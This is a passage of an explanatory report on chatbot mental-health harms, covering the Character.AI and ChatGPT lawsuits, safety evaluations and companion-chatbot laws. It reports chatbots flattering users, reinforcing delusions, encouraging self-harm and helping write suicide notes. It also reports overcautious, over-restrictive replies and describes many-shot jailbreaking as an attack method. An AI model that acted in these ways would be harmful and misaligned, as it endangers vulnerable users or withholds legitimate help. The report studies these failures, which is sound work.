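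If a chatbot's replies are speech, the First Amendment to the US Constitution might protect the company even if they caused a death. In *McCollum v. CBS* (1988), a California appeal court rejected a claim against the singer Ozzy Osbourne by the parents of a 19-year-old who had killed himself after listening to Osbourne's music. *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, by the free-speech group FIRE, takes a similar view of chatbots and points out that the First Amendment has barred such claims against other media for decades. But a chatbot, unlike a songwriter, writes each reply for one person, who may have just said that they want to die.

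AI companies may also rely on Section 230, an American law that protects online services from being sued over what other people post. The law seems poorly suited to chatbots, since the company's own model generates the replies.

### The Garcia ruling and settlement

Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, its founders and Google over the death of her son, Sewell Setzer. On 21 May 2025 a federal judge in Florida, Anne Conway, allowed most of Garcia's claims to go ahead, as Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide* (2025) reports. At that stage a judge assumes the plaintiff's factual allegations are true and decides whether they could support a claim, so Conway didn't find that the chatbot had caused Setzer's death.

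Conway held that the app counted as a product where Garcia's claims concerned defects in the app "rather than ideas or expressions within the app". She also held that Garcia had properly alleged a duty of care, because releasing the app had "created a foreseeable risk of harm". She let Garcia sue Google as a component maker because Garcia alleged that Google had contributed technology and helped integrate it into the app. Google said that it had not designed or managed the app. Conway dismissed one claim, for intentional infliction of emotional distress.

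Conway accepted that Character.AI could rely on its users' right to receive speech, but she wasn't prepared to hold "at this stage" that the chatbot's output was speech. Eric Goldman, a law professor, calls that refusal clearly wrong in the blog post *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, because stringing words together is speech. He also rejects the distinction between the app's defects and its ideas. One alleged defect was the lack of an age check, but he thinks nobody can explain why a defect matters without discussing what the app does.

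Goldman also questions the claim that Character.AI should have warned people about the risks. Garcia alleged that she would have stopped her son from using the app if she had known about its dangers. A warning could have saved him this way only if she had seen it, and he was the one using the app. Conway accepted the allegation for the time being, but at trial Garcia would have needed evidence for each step.

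The case never reached trial. In July 2025 Conway refused to let the companies appeal early, and a settlement was disclosed in a court filing on 7 January 2026. The defendants also settled four other cases in New York, Colorado and Texas, and the terms weren't immediately available, according to ABC17 News. The court dismissed Garcia's case and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the agreement or show good cause to reopen it, as JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) reports. Companies settle for many reasons, including cost and publicity, so the settlement is poor evidence of whether the chatbot caused Setzer's death.

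### The coordinated cases against OpenAI

On 3 February 2026, Judge Stephen Murphy in San Francisco brought together 12 California lawsuits as the *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (JCCP 5431). Coordination lets one judge manage cases that raise similar issues. It is not a ruling on who is right. OpenAI supported coordination, while Adam Raine's father and First County Bank, the plaintiff in another of the cases, opposed it. Murphy paused the lawsuits until a coordination judge took over.

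According to The San Francisco Focal, there were 33 coordinated lawsuits by 1 December 2026, and they are now before Judge Ethan Schulman. Most accuse OpenAI of strict product liability, negligence and wrongful death. News reports and legal commentary up to that date mention neither a trial date nor a ruling on whether ChatGPT caused any of the harm.

In their petition, the first group of plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT misses opportunities to intervene when users express ambivalence or insight. This could be one of their stronger arguments on causation, because a better reply is most likely to save someone who is still undecided. The argument depends on finding such moments in each person's transcript.

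OpenAI argues that ChatGPT is a service, and also denies having caused Raine's death. It cites his earlier suicidal thoughts, which are relevant to whether he would have died without ChatGPT but don't rule out that ChatGPT made those thoughts worse.

Some plaintiffs, including Allan Brooks, are suing over psychological harm to themselves. Brooks came to believe he had made a mathematical breakthrough. In one respect, causation should be easier to prove in his case, because he can testify about how ChatGPT's replies affected him. His delusion also collapsed soon after Gemini dismissed the discovery, which suggests that an honest answer from ChatGPT might have ended it sooner. Bereaved families rarely have such evidence of what a different reply would have done.

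### The Soelberg case

Stein-Erik Soelberg, the man described earlier who asked ChatGPT to look for hidden messages in a restaurant receipt, killed his 83-year-old mother and then himself in August 2025. The deaths have led to two lawsuits. First County Bank is suing in state court on behalf of his mother's estate, in one of the 12 cases that Murphy coordinated. Emily Lyons, who administers Soelberg's own estate, sued OpenAI in federal court in December 2025, according to Courthouse News.

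Lyons alleges that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to flatter and validate its users. She also alleges that ChatGPT told Soelberg that his friends were trying to kill him, and that his mother was spying on him and had tried to kill him, The Answer San Diego reports in *OpenAI can't pull plug on family's suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*. OpenAI asked the federal court to dismiss or pause the case because of a similar case in state court.

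On 13 April 2026, Judge Richard Seeborg refused to halt the federal wrongful death suit against OpenAI. Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) reports that he found "substantial doubt" that the state case would resolve everything in the federal one, partly because the two concern different harms. His decision was about which courts should hear the claims, and no court has found that ChatGPT caused either death.

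The two deaths also raise different problems of causation. Lyons has to answer the argument that Soelberg's suicide was his own act. The estate of Soelberg's mother has to show that OpenAI is responsible for a killing committed by someone else, and that the company could have foreseen violence against a person who wasn't the user.

OpenAI has already contested a similar claim by a woman who alleges that ChatGPT encouraged the gunman in the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University. It says it couldn't have known what he planned and had no duty to give a warning that could have prevented the shooting, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. If the allegations about Soelberg are accurate, his mother's estate has a somewhat stronger argument on foreseeability, because ChatGPT had specifically described her as a danger to him.

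### Lawsuits by states

Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026. The state's attorney general had already opened a criminal investigation of the company, according to Faegre Drinker's *OpenAI Trial, Colorado Litigation, and Other AI Developments* (2026). On 14 October the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed their own lawsuits.

The eight states mainly accuse OpenAI of making unfounded safety claims about its products, especially to parents (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). The states' examples of harm include ChatGPT encouraging delusions, giving dangerous medical advice, and assisting with suicide and violence or failing to discourage them. They also allege that OpenAI used sycophancy and imitated human emotion to make users dependent, and that it collected children's data without proper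 consent.

These are still allegations. The states share the same lawyers, and large passages of their complaints are identical, so the eight lawsuits aren't independent investigations.

Unlike a bereaved family, a state that accuses a company of misleading the public about safety generally doesn't have to prove that the product caused a particular death. A court could therefore find that OpenAI deceived parents about the risks without deciding whether ChatGPT has ever caused a suicide.

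## Safeguards and how well they work

Companies can try to prevent harm by training models to respond safely, intervening during conversations, or restricting who can use the models. Tests suggest that the best models now respond to delusions and suicidal thoughts much better than GPT-4o did. But nearly all of these tests score the chatbot's replies, so they can't show how many people these improvements have protected.

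### The main measures

The most basic safeguard is to train the model to respond differently. OpenAI had clinicians write ideal replies to difficult messages, and in October 2025 it released a version of GPT-5 trained to follow their advice. OpenAI reported that psychiatrists and psychologists who compared it with GPT-4o in hard conversations found 39% fewer undesirable replies about psychosis, mania and similar problems, 52% fewer about suicide and self-harm, and 42% fewer about emotional reliance.

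OpenAI's automated tests gave more favourable results. In the conversations about psychosis and mania, the share of replies that met the company's standards rose from 27% with the previous version of GPT-5 to 92% with the newer one. The two comparisons have different starting points, so they don't contradict each other. But OpenAI used the same written guides to train and test the model, which makes a high score more likely.

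Training can also target sycophancy directly. Anthropic reports that, after it added training data on relationship guidance, Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic half as often as Opus 4.6 in conversations about relationships. Sycophancy also fell on other topics.

A second approach is to detect distress during the conversation. Anthropic's *Protecting the well-being of our users* describes a classifier, a small AI model that scans chats on Claude.ai for signs of suicidal thoughts. When it finds them, a banner offers helplines and other human support. OpenAI uses classifiers to block replies that break its rules, and it moves sensitive conversations from some models to safer ones.

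ChatGPT also refers suicidal users to a helpline, but Platformer points out that people can easily ignore these messages. In February 2026, OpenAI said it would soon let adults name a trusted contact, such as a friend, who would be harder to ignore.

ChatGPT suggests taking a break during very long sessions. That is a mild measure for someone as absorbed as Allan Brooks was. A hard limit would do more to interrupt a spiral, but it could also cut someone off during a crisis.

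Companies have different policies for minors. OpenAI introduced parental controls in September 2025. Character.AI stopped under-18s from having open-ended conversations with its characters that November. Anthropic requires users to confirm that they are 18 or over, and disables an account if it finds that the user is a minor. A 15-year-old who lies about his age and never mentions school may escape notice, although Anthropic has been developing a classifier to detect subtler signs that a user is underage. Common Sense Media found that Claude handled clear emergencies well but often misjudged when to give information, when to listen and when to refer users to help. It advises teenagers not to use Claude for emotional support.

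Finally, a company can withdraw a model altogether, as OpenAI eventually did with GPT-4o.

### Why safeguards can weaken in long conversations

In August 2025 OpenAI admitted in *Helping people when they need it most* that ChatGPT's safeguards worked best in short exchanges and could become less reliable in long ones. For example, ChatGPT might correctly give a helpline number when someone first mentioned suicide but break its rules many messages later.

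This is probably because a model's replies depend on the conversation as well as on its training. Each reply is based on the earlier messages that fit in the model's context window, the amount of text it can process at once, and tends to continue the user's tone and assumptions. If the model has already agreed 50 times that the user is decoding secret messages, agreeing again fits the pattern better than warning the user.

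Context windows have also grown. The first ChatGPT could take in about 3,000 words, so it soon lost track of a developing delusion, while some newer models can take in hundreds of thousands. *"AI Psychosis" in Context* (Nicholls, Hutto and colleagues, 2026) compares the problem to "many-shot jailbreaking", in which an attacker fills the context window with examples of a forbidden behaviour until the model copies it. A person with delusions may do something similar without meaning to.

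Nicholls and colleagues tested this with a 116-turn conversation in which a researcher played Lee, a depressed and withdrawn man who comes to believe that reality is a computer simulation. They gave five models the whole conversation, the first 50 turns or none of it, followed by one of 12 test messages. Lee wanted to stop his psychiatric medication in one message and cut off his family in another. Human raters scored the replies for risk and safety from 0 to 3.

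GPT-4o's average risk score rose from 0.77 with no history to 1.50 with half the conversation and 2.12 with all of it. The model was fairly cautious at first but ended up claiming to be an emergent mind. Grok 4.1 Fast already scored 1.65 with no history. But Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 Instant became safer as the conversation got longer. They pointed Lee towards help more strongly and often acknowledged that their earlier replies had been wrong.

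A long conversation gives a model more bad examples to copy, but also more evidence that the user is ill. The model's training seems to determine which matters more. This finding comes from only one invented conversation, though, and by the end Lee's illness was hard to miss.

In *DelusionEval*, Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026) used real conversations and got less reassuring results. They took 589 excerpts, usually about 20 messages long, from the chat logs of 18 of the 19 users whose delusional spirals Moore's team had already studied. After each user message, they had a newer model reply in place of the original chatbot. In a separate analysis, when they also gave the model 350 messages from before the excerpt, the share of replies that failed to discourage self-harm when the user expressed suicidal thoughts rose from 30.0% to 41.1%.

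Every 100 extra messages also raised the rate of delusional replies by about four percentage points and the rate of over-attached replies, such as expressions of love, by about six. These estimates account for how often the chatbot had behaved that way earlier in the conversation, so copying its own past behaviour can't be the whole explanation.

### Whether brief tests predict long use

Anthropic's results from late 2025 show how much a brief test can miss. The company tested three models on single messages with a clear risk of suicide or self-harm, then on whole conversations. In a third test, each model took over real conversations, some of which an older Claude model had handled badly. The table shows how often the replies were appropriate.

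| Model | Single message | Whole conversation | Taking over midway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 97.2% | 56% | 36% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 98.7% | 78% | 73% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.6% | 86% | 91% |

The three models differ by only 1.5 percentage points on single messages, but by 55 points in the hardest test. A company that relied on the single-message results would have thought Opus 4.1 nearly as safe as its successors.

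OpenAI has also changed its tests to include very long conversations seeded with bad replies from past models. It reported in October 2025 that its newest models were over 95% reliable in a set of difficult long conversations. In May 2026 it added "safety summaries", short notes that carry warning signs from one chat to the next. *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that the update improved safe responses by 50% in long conversations about suicide and self-harm. This is a relative figure, so it could mean a rise from 40% to 60% or from 60% to 90%.

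Even a test with long conversations has weaknesses. Replaying an old transcript could make a new model look worse than it is, because the model might never have created that situation itself. But Moore and colleagues' test left out memory, and memory might make real use riskier.

### Two comparisons of ChatGPT versions

*Evaluation of large language model chatbot responses to psychotic prompts* (Shen, Hamati and colleagues, 2026) tested how three versions of ChatGPT responded to single messages. The researchers wrote 79 messages that reflected symptoms such as paranoia, grandiosity or hallucinations, and matched each with an ordinary message of similar length and style. They sent all 158 to each version in August 2025. Clinicians who didn't know which version had replied rated each answer as completely appropriate, somewhat appropriate or completely inappropriate.

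With the free version, the odds of a worse rating were 25.84 times as high for psychotic messages as for ordinary ones (95% confidence interval 12.45 to 53.66). For GPT-5 Auto, the paid default, the figure was 8.53. A second analysis, of each version separately, gave 43.37 for the free version, 14.15 for GPT-4o and 9.08 for GPT-5 Auto, which is why the free version's figure appears as 26 in some reports and 43 in others.

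News reports often turned these odds into statements that the free version was 26 times more likely to respond badly, which exaggerates the difference. Suppose 5% of ordinary messages got a reply that was less than fully appropriate:

odds for ordinary messages = 5 / 95 ≈ 0.053

odds for psychotic messages = 0.053 × 25.84 ≈ 1.36

share of psychotic messages = 1.36 / 2.36 ≈ 58%

In this example, poor replies would be between 11 and 12 times as common, not 26. That is still very bad.

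It is less clear whether GPT-5 was safer than GPT-4o. Amandeep Jutla, one of the researchers, said they saw no difference (Dolan, 2026, *ChatGPT's free version is 26 times more likely to respond inappropriately*). But the confidence intervals are wide (4.24 to 21.02 for GPT-5 Auto and 6.12 to 37.23 for GPT-4o), so GPT-5 could have been considerably safer without the study detecting it. There was stronger evidence that the free version was less safe than the paid versions. This matters because only about 50 million of ChatGPT's 900 million users subscribe, and people at risk of psychosis are more likely than others to be poor.

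*LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) compared GPT-4o and GPT-5 in 20-turn conversations. It also compared each model on the ChatGPT website and through the API, an interface that lets developers send messages to a model from their own programs. Most researchers use the API because it's quick and cheap, but ordinary users use the website.

The AI model Kimi K2 played a trusting user who was open to strange ideas. Its 14 opening messages covered topics such as weather control, signs hidden in everyday noise and feeling invincible after two hours' sleep. For the website conversations, research assistants copied every message across by hand. Two assistants graded each reply, scoring the strength of each instance of a behaviour from 1 to 3. The table shows the average total score per reply.

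| Behaviour | GPT-4o, API | GPT-4o, website | GPT-5, API | GPT-5, website |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All harmful behaviour | 12.70 | 7.40 | 1.95 | 2.26 |
| Reinforcing delusions | 6.59 | 3.57 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| Sycophancy | 1.98 | 1.66 | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| All helpful behaviour | 0.29 | 2.39 | 5.05 | 3.22 |
| Pushing back | 0.06 | 0.31 | 0.63 | 0.44 |
| Suggesting outside help | 0.02 | 0.81 | 1.50 | 0.85 |

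On the website, GPT-5 showed less than a third as much harmful behaviour as GPT-4o. The two models reinforced delusions about equally in the first few turns and differed only later, so a five-turn test could have missed the improvement. They suggested outside help about equally often, but GPT-4o did so mostly near the start, while GPT-5 did so more as the conversation got worse.

GPT-5 still had flaws. It flattered the user more than it pushed back. In one conversation, it went along with a simulated user who claimed to be calling a helpline, riding in an ambulance and then arriving at hospital, all while typing.

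Testing only through the API would have made ChatGPT look much more dangerous than it was with GPT-4o, and slightly safer than it was with GPT-5. The website may have had different instructions, filters or training. An audit can also go out of date within weeks, even if the product's name hasn't changed. In August 2025, GPT-5 showed about ten times as much harmful behaviour as helpful behaviour through the API, but by October it showed more helpful behaviour than harmful. The large differences in the table are more reliable than the small ones, because each version was tested in only 14 conversations and agreement between the graders was moderate.

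### Whether more capable models are safer

In Moore and colleagues' tests of several generations of models, GPT-4 Turbo gave delusional replies, such as endorsing a false belief, 32.3% of the time. Although OpenAI's models became more capable throughout, the rate rose to 50.3% for GPT-4o before falling to 15.6% for GPT-5.4. GPT-5.4 also discouraged suicide, self-harm or violence in 63.2% of the relevant cases, compared with 13.2% for GPT-4 Turbo.

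Larger models weren't consistently safer. GPT-5.4 mini gave fewer delusional replies than GPT-5.4, but Gemini 2.5 Pro gave more than the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite (64.1% against 56.0%). Claude Opus 4.7's replies were over-attached 27.0% of the time, about twice the rate of the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Letting GPT-5.4 reason for longer made no significant difference. One model from Alibaba's Qwen family produced reasoning that justified harmful replies by treating the conversation as fiction or roleplay.

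These results suggest that what a company trains its model to do matters more than how capable the model is. Greater capability may help a model recognise a user's delusion, but it also helps the model build on it.

*Lost in Delusion* (Aquilina, Nihalani and colleagues, 2026) found a similar divide in 4,200 simulated conversations in which a distressed user either had a delusion or didn't. When the user was delusional, GPT-5.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 supported the delusion in fewer than 5% of replies, compared with 41% for Llama 3.3 70B and 53% to 61% for three smaller open models. The weaker models recognised distress about equally well in both kinds of conversation, but were much less likely to suggest help when the user was delusional.

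Safeguards that only look for distress can miss delusions. Telling the models to assess the user's distress before replying didn't make them support delusions less. They did better when they had to check for a delusion and had guidance on how to respond, but the most vulnerable models didn't check reliably. Companies also can't add a banner to copies of open models that people run on their own laptops.

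In the broadest recent test, the non-profit Transluce ran more than 50,000 simulated conversations with users who were suicidal, psychotic or manic. It tested 77 model versions, according to Jordan News' *A Concerning Gap in AI Chatbots* (2026). Axios' *Study: Chatbots are getting better at identifying suicide risk* (2026) reports that leading models were far less likely than earlier ones to encourage suicide openly or reinforce delusions. However, most were too willing to help with farewell notes or fiction about suicide when the user's distress should have been apparent, and might recommend a helpline but still write the note.

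A test that only checks for a helpline number would count that reply as a success. Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* (2026) reports that another test, by the company Mpathic, also found that models handled explicit suicide risk better than subtler signs, and did worse on eating disorders than on suicide. Transluce published its results in August 2026, so models released since then may behave differently.

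### Safeguards against political persuasion

Companies have done less to limit political persuasion. OpenAI's usage policies forbid campaigning and lobbying. Anthropic relaxed a similar ban in September 2025 and now mainly prohibits political uses that are deceptive, disrupt elections or target particular voters.

These rules depend on the company noticing who is using its model and why. The models rarely refuse to argue for an ordinary political position, and only one chatbot in Chen and colleagues' second experiment declined. Refusing would often be unreasonable, since the same request could come from a student preparing for a debate. Companies catch some offenders, as Anthropic did with the operation that impersonated an Iranian activist, but a campaign that loses its account can switch to an open model.

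Developers also publish frameworks that list the dangerous abilities they will test for before releasing a model. In 2025 two of them made opposite decisions about persuasion. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* had listed persuasion as a risk category since 2023, but the April 2025 version dropped it and left the problem to usage rules, guidance on how models should behave, and investigations of misuse. That September, Google DeepMind added "harmful manipulation" to its *Frontier Safety Framework*. The new category covers models that people could misuse to substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, causing severe harm on a large scale.

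OpenAI's decision is defensible because these frameworks are meant for catastrophic risks, and most of the effect of a persuasive conversation wears off within months. But a company that tests for persuasion before each release is more likely to notice a sudden jump, as Google could have done with Gemini 3 Pro. Neither approach does much about delusional spirals, in which a chatbot can badly harm one person without being unusually persuasive.

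Another proposal is to label AI messages so that people can be on their guard. Gallegos and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, showed 1,601 Americans AI-written arguments about public policy. Some were told that an AI had written the argument, some that a human expert had, and some were told nothing. Nearly everyone who saw a label believed it, but the labels had no significant effect on how far people's opinions moved. This fits Lin and colleagues' election experiments, in which many participants changed their minds even though they knew the chatbot would try to persuade them.

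Labels may still be worth having. People in these experiments had agreed to read the message, but a voter who learns that a text comes from a machine can delete it. Labels also prevent the kind of deception that the Iranian activist's contacts faced, at least when the sender obeys the law.

### Laws on companion chatbots

New York's law on AI companions took effect on 5 November 2025. Companies must have a procedure for detecting suicidal thoughts or self-harm and referring users to crisis services. They must also tell users, at the start and at least every three hours during continued use, that they aren't talking to a human. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day.

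California's SB 243, in force since 1 January 2026, requires chatbot companies to have a procedure for dealing with suicidal thoughts and to publish it. They must disclose that the chatbot is an AI if a reasonable person could be misled. When a company knows that a user is a minor, it must remind the user every three hours to take a break and take steps to prevent sexually explicit material. People harmed by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation. From July 2027, companies must report each year how many crisis referrals they have made.

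The reminders are mostly meant to correct the belief that the chatbot is human, which the people in the best-documented cases didn't hold. Brooks knew he was talking to ChatGPT, and the UCSF patient Ms A understood how language models work. The reminder to take a break could be more useful, but three hours is a long time for a child in crisis to wait for it.

The required referrals address the problem more directly, though the major companies already made them. A law can force smaller companion apps to make referrals too, and makes it harder for any company to stop later. But a company could have a referral procedure and still run a dangerous product. Counting referrals won't show whether a product is dangerous, because a high count could mean good detection, many false alarms or many suicidal users.

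California's governor vetoed a stricter bill, AB 1064, in October 2025. It would have allowed children to use companion chatbots only if the chatbots could not foreseeably cause certain harms, such as encouraging self-harm. He argued that its restrictions were so broad they might amount to a ban for minors.

### What safeguards cost

False alarms are unavoidable when so few people are in danger, but the harm they do depends on the response. Anthropic's classifier deliberately flags fiction about suicide, so a novelist may see an unnecessary banner, which does little harm. Losing an account or getting a visit from the police because of a misunderstanding would be much worse. Anthropic's models refused harmless requests about suicide, such as questions about prevention research, less than 0.1% of the time.

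OpenAI lets people appeal bans and reserves the right to contact others in some sensitive cases. In August 2025 it said that human reviewers might refer an imminent threat against someone else to the police, but that it wasn't referring self-harm cases, to protect people's privacy. This policy could lead to deaths that a police visit would have prevented. But people who expected a visit might stop mentioning suicidal thoughts, which would make them harder to help.

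Safety summaries help ChatGPT recognise danger across separate chats, but they have a similar drawback because OpenAI has to keep notes on some of the most private things people write. OpenAI says it keeps the summaries only for a limited time and uses them only for serious safety concerns. In its own evaluations, they scored 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy, so some contain mistakes. A mistake could lead ChatGPT to treat a healthy person as suicidal.

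Models that push back more can also annoy users. In another of Anthropic's tests, models continued old conversations in which Claude might have been sycophantic. Haiku 4.5 corrected course 37% of the time and Opus 4.5 only 10%. Anthropic attributes the difference to having trained Haiku to push back more, which users sometimes found excessive. Most people would find a chatbot that questions every unusual idea tiresome, and some would find it insulting.

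Sam Altman made a similar argument in October 2025. He said OpenAI had made ChatGPT "pretty restrictive" because of mental health concerns, and that this made it less useful and enjoyable for many people without such problems. He promised to relax the restrictions in most cases. The commentary *AI Craziness Mitigation Efforts* describes some of OpenAI's measures as clumsy but better than nothing.

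Withdrawing GPT-4o was the most painful measure for some users. When OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5 in August 2025, many complained that the new model was cold and had forgotten their rapport and private language, as Kirgis and colleagues describe. Some called the replacement the first "killing" of an AI model. OpenAI quickly restored GPT-4o for paying customers, and Altman later promised a version with a more similar personality for those who wanted it. The company retired GPT-4o in 2026.

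Those users lost something they valued, and withdrawing the model gradually while helping them find other support would have been kinder than removing it suddenly. But their distress doesn't show that GPT-4o was good for them. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, people became more attached to warm chatbots without becoming less lonely or depressed. Letting adults choose a warmer model respects their freedom, but the people most likely to choose one may include those who are already too attached.
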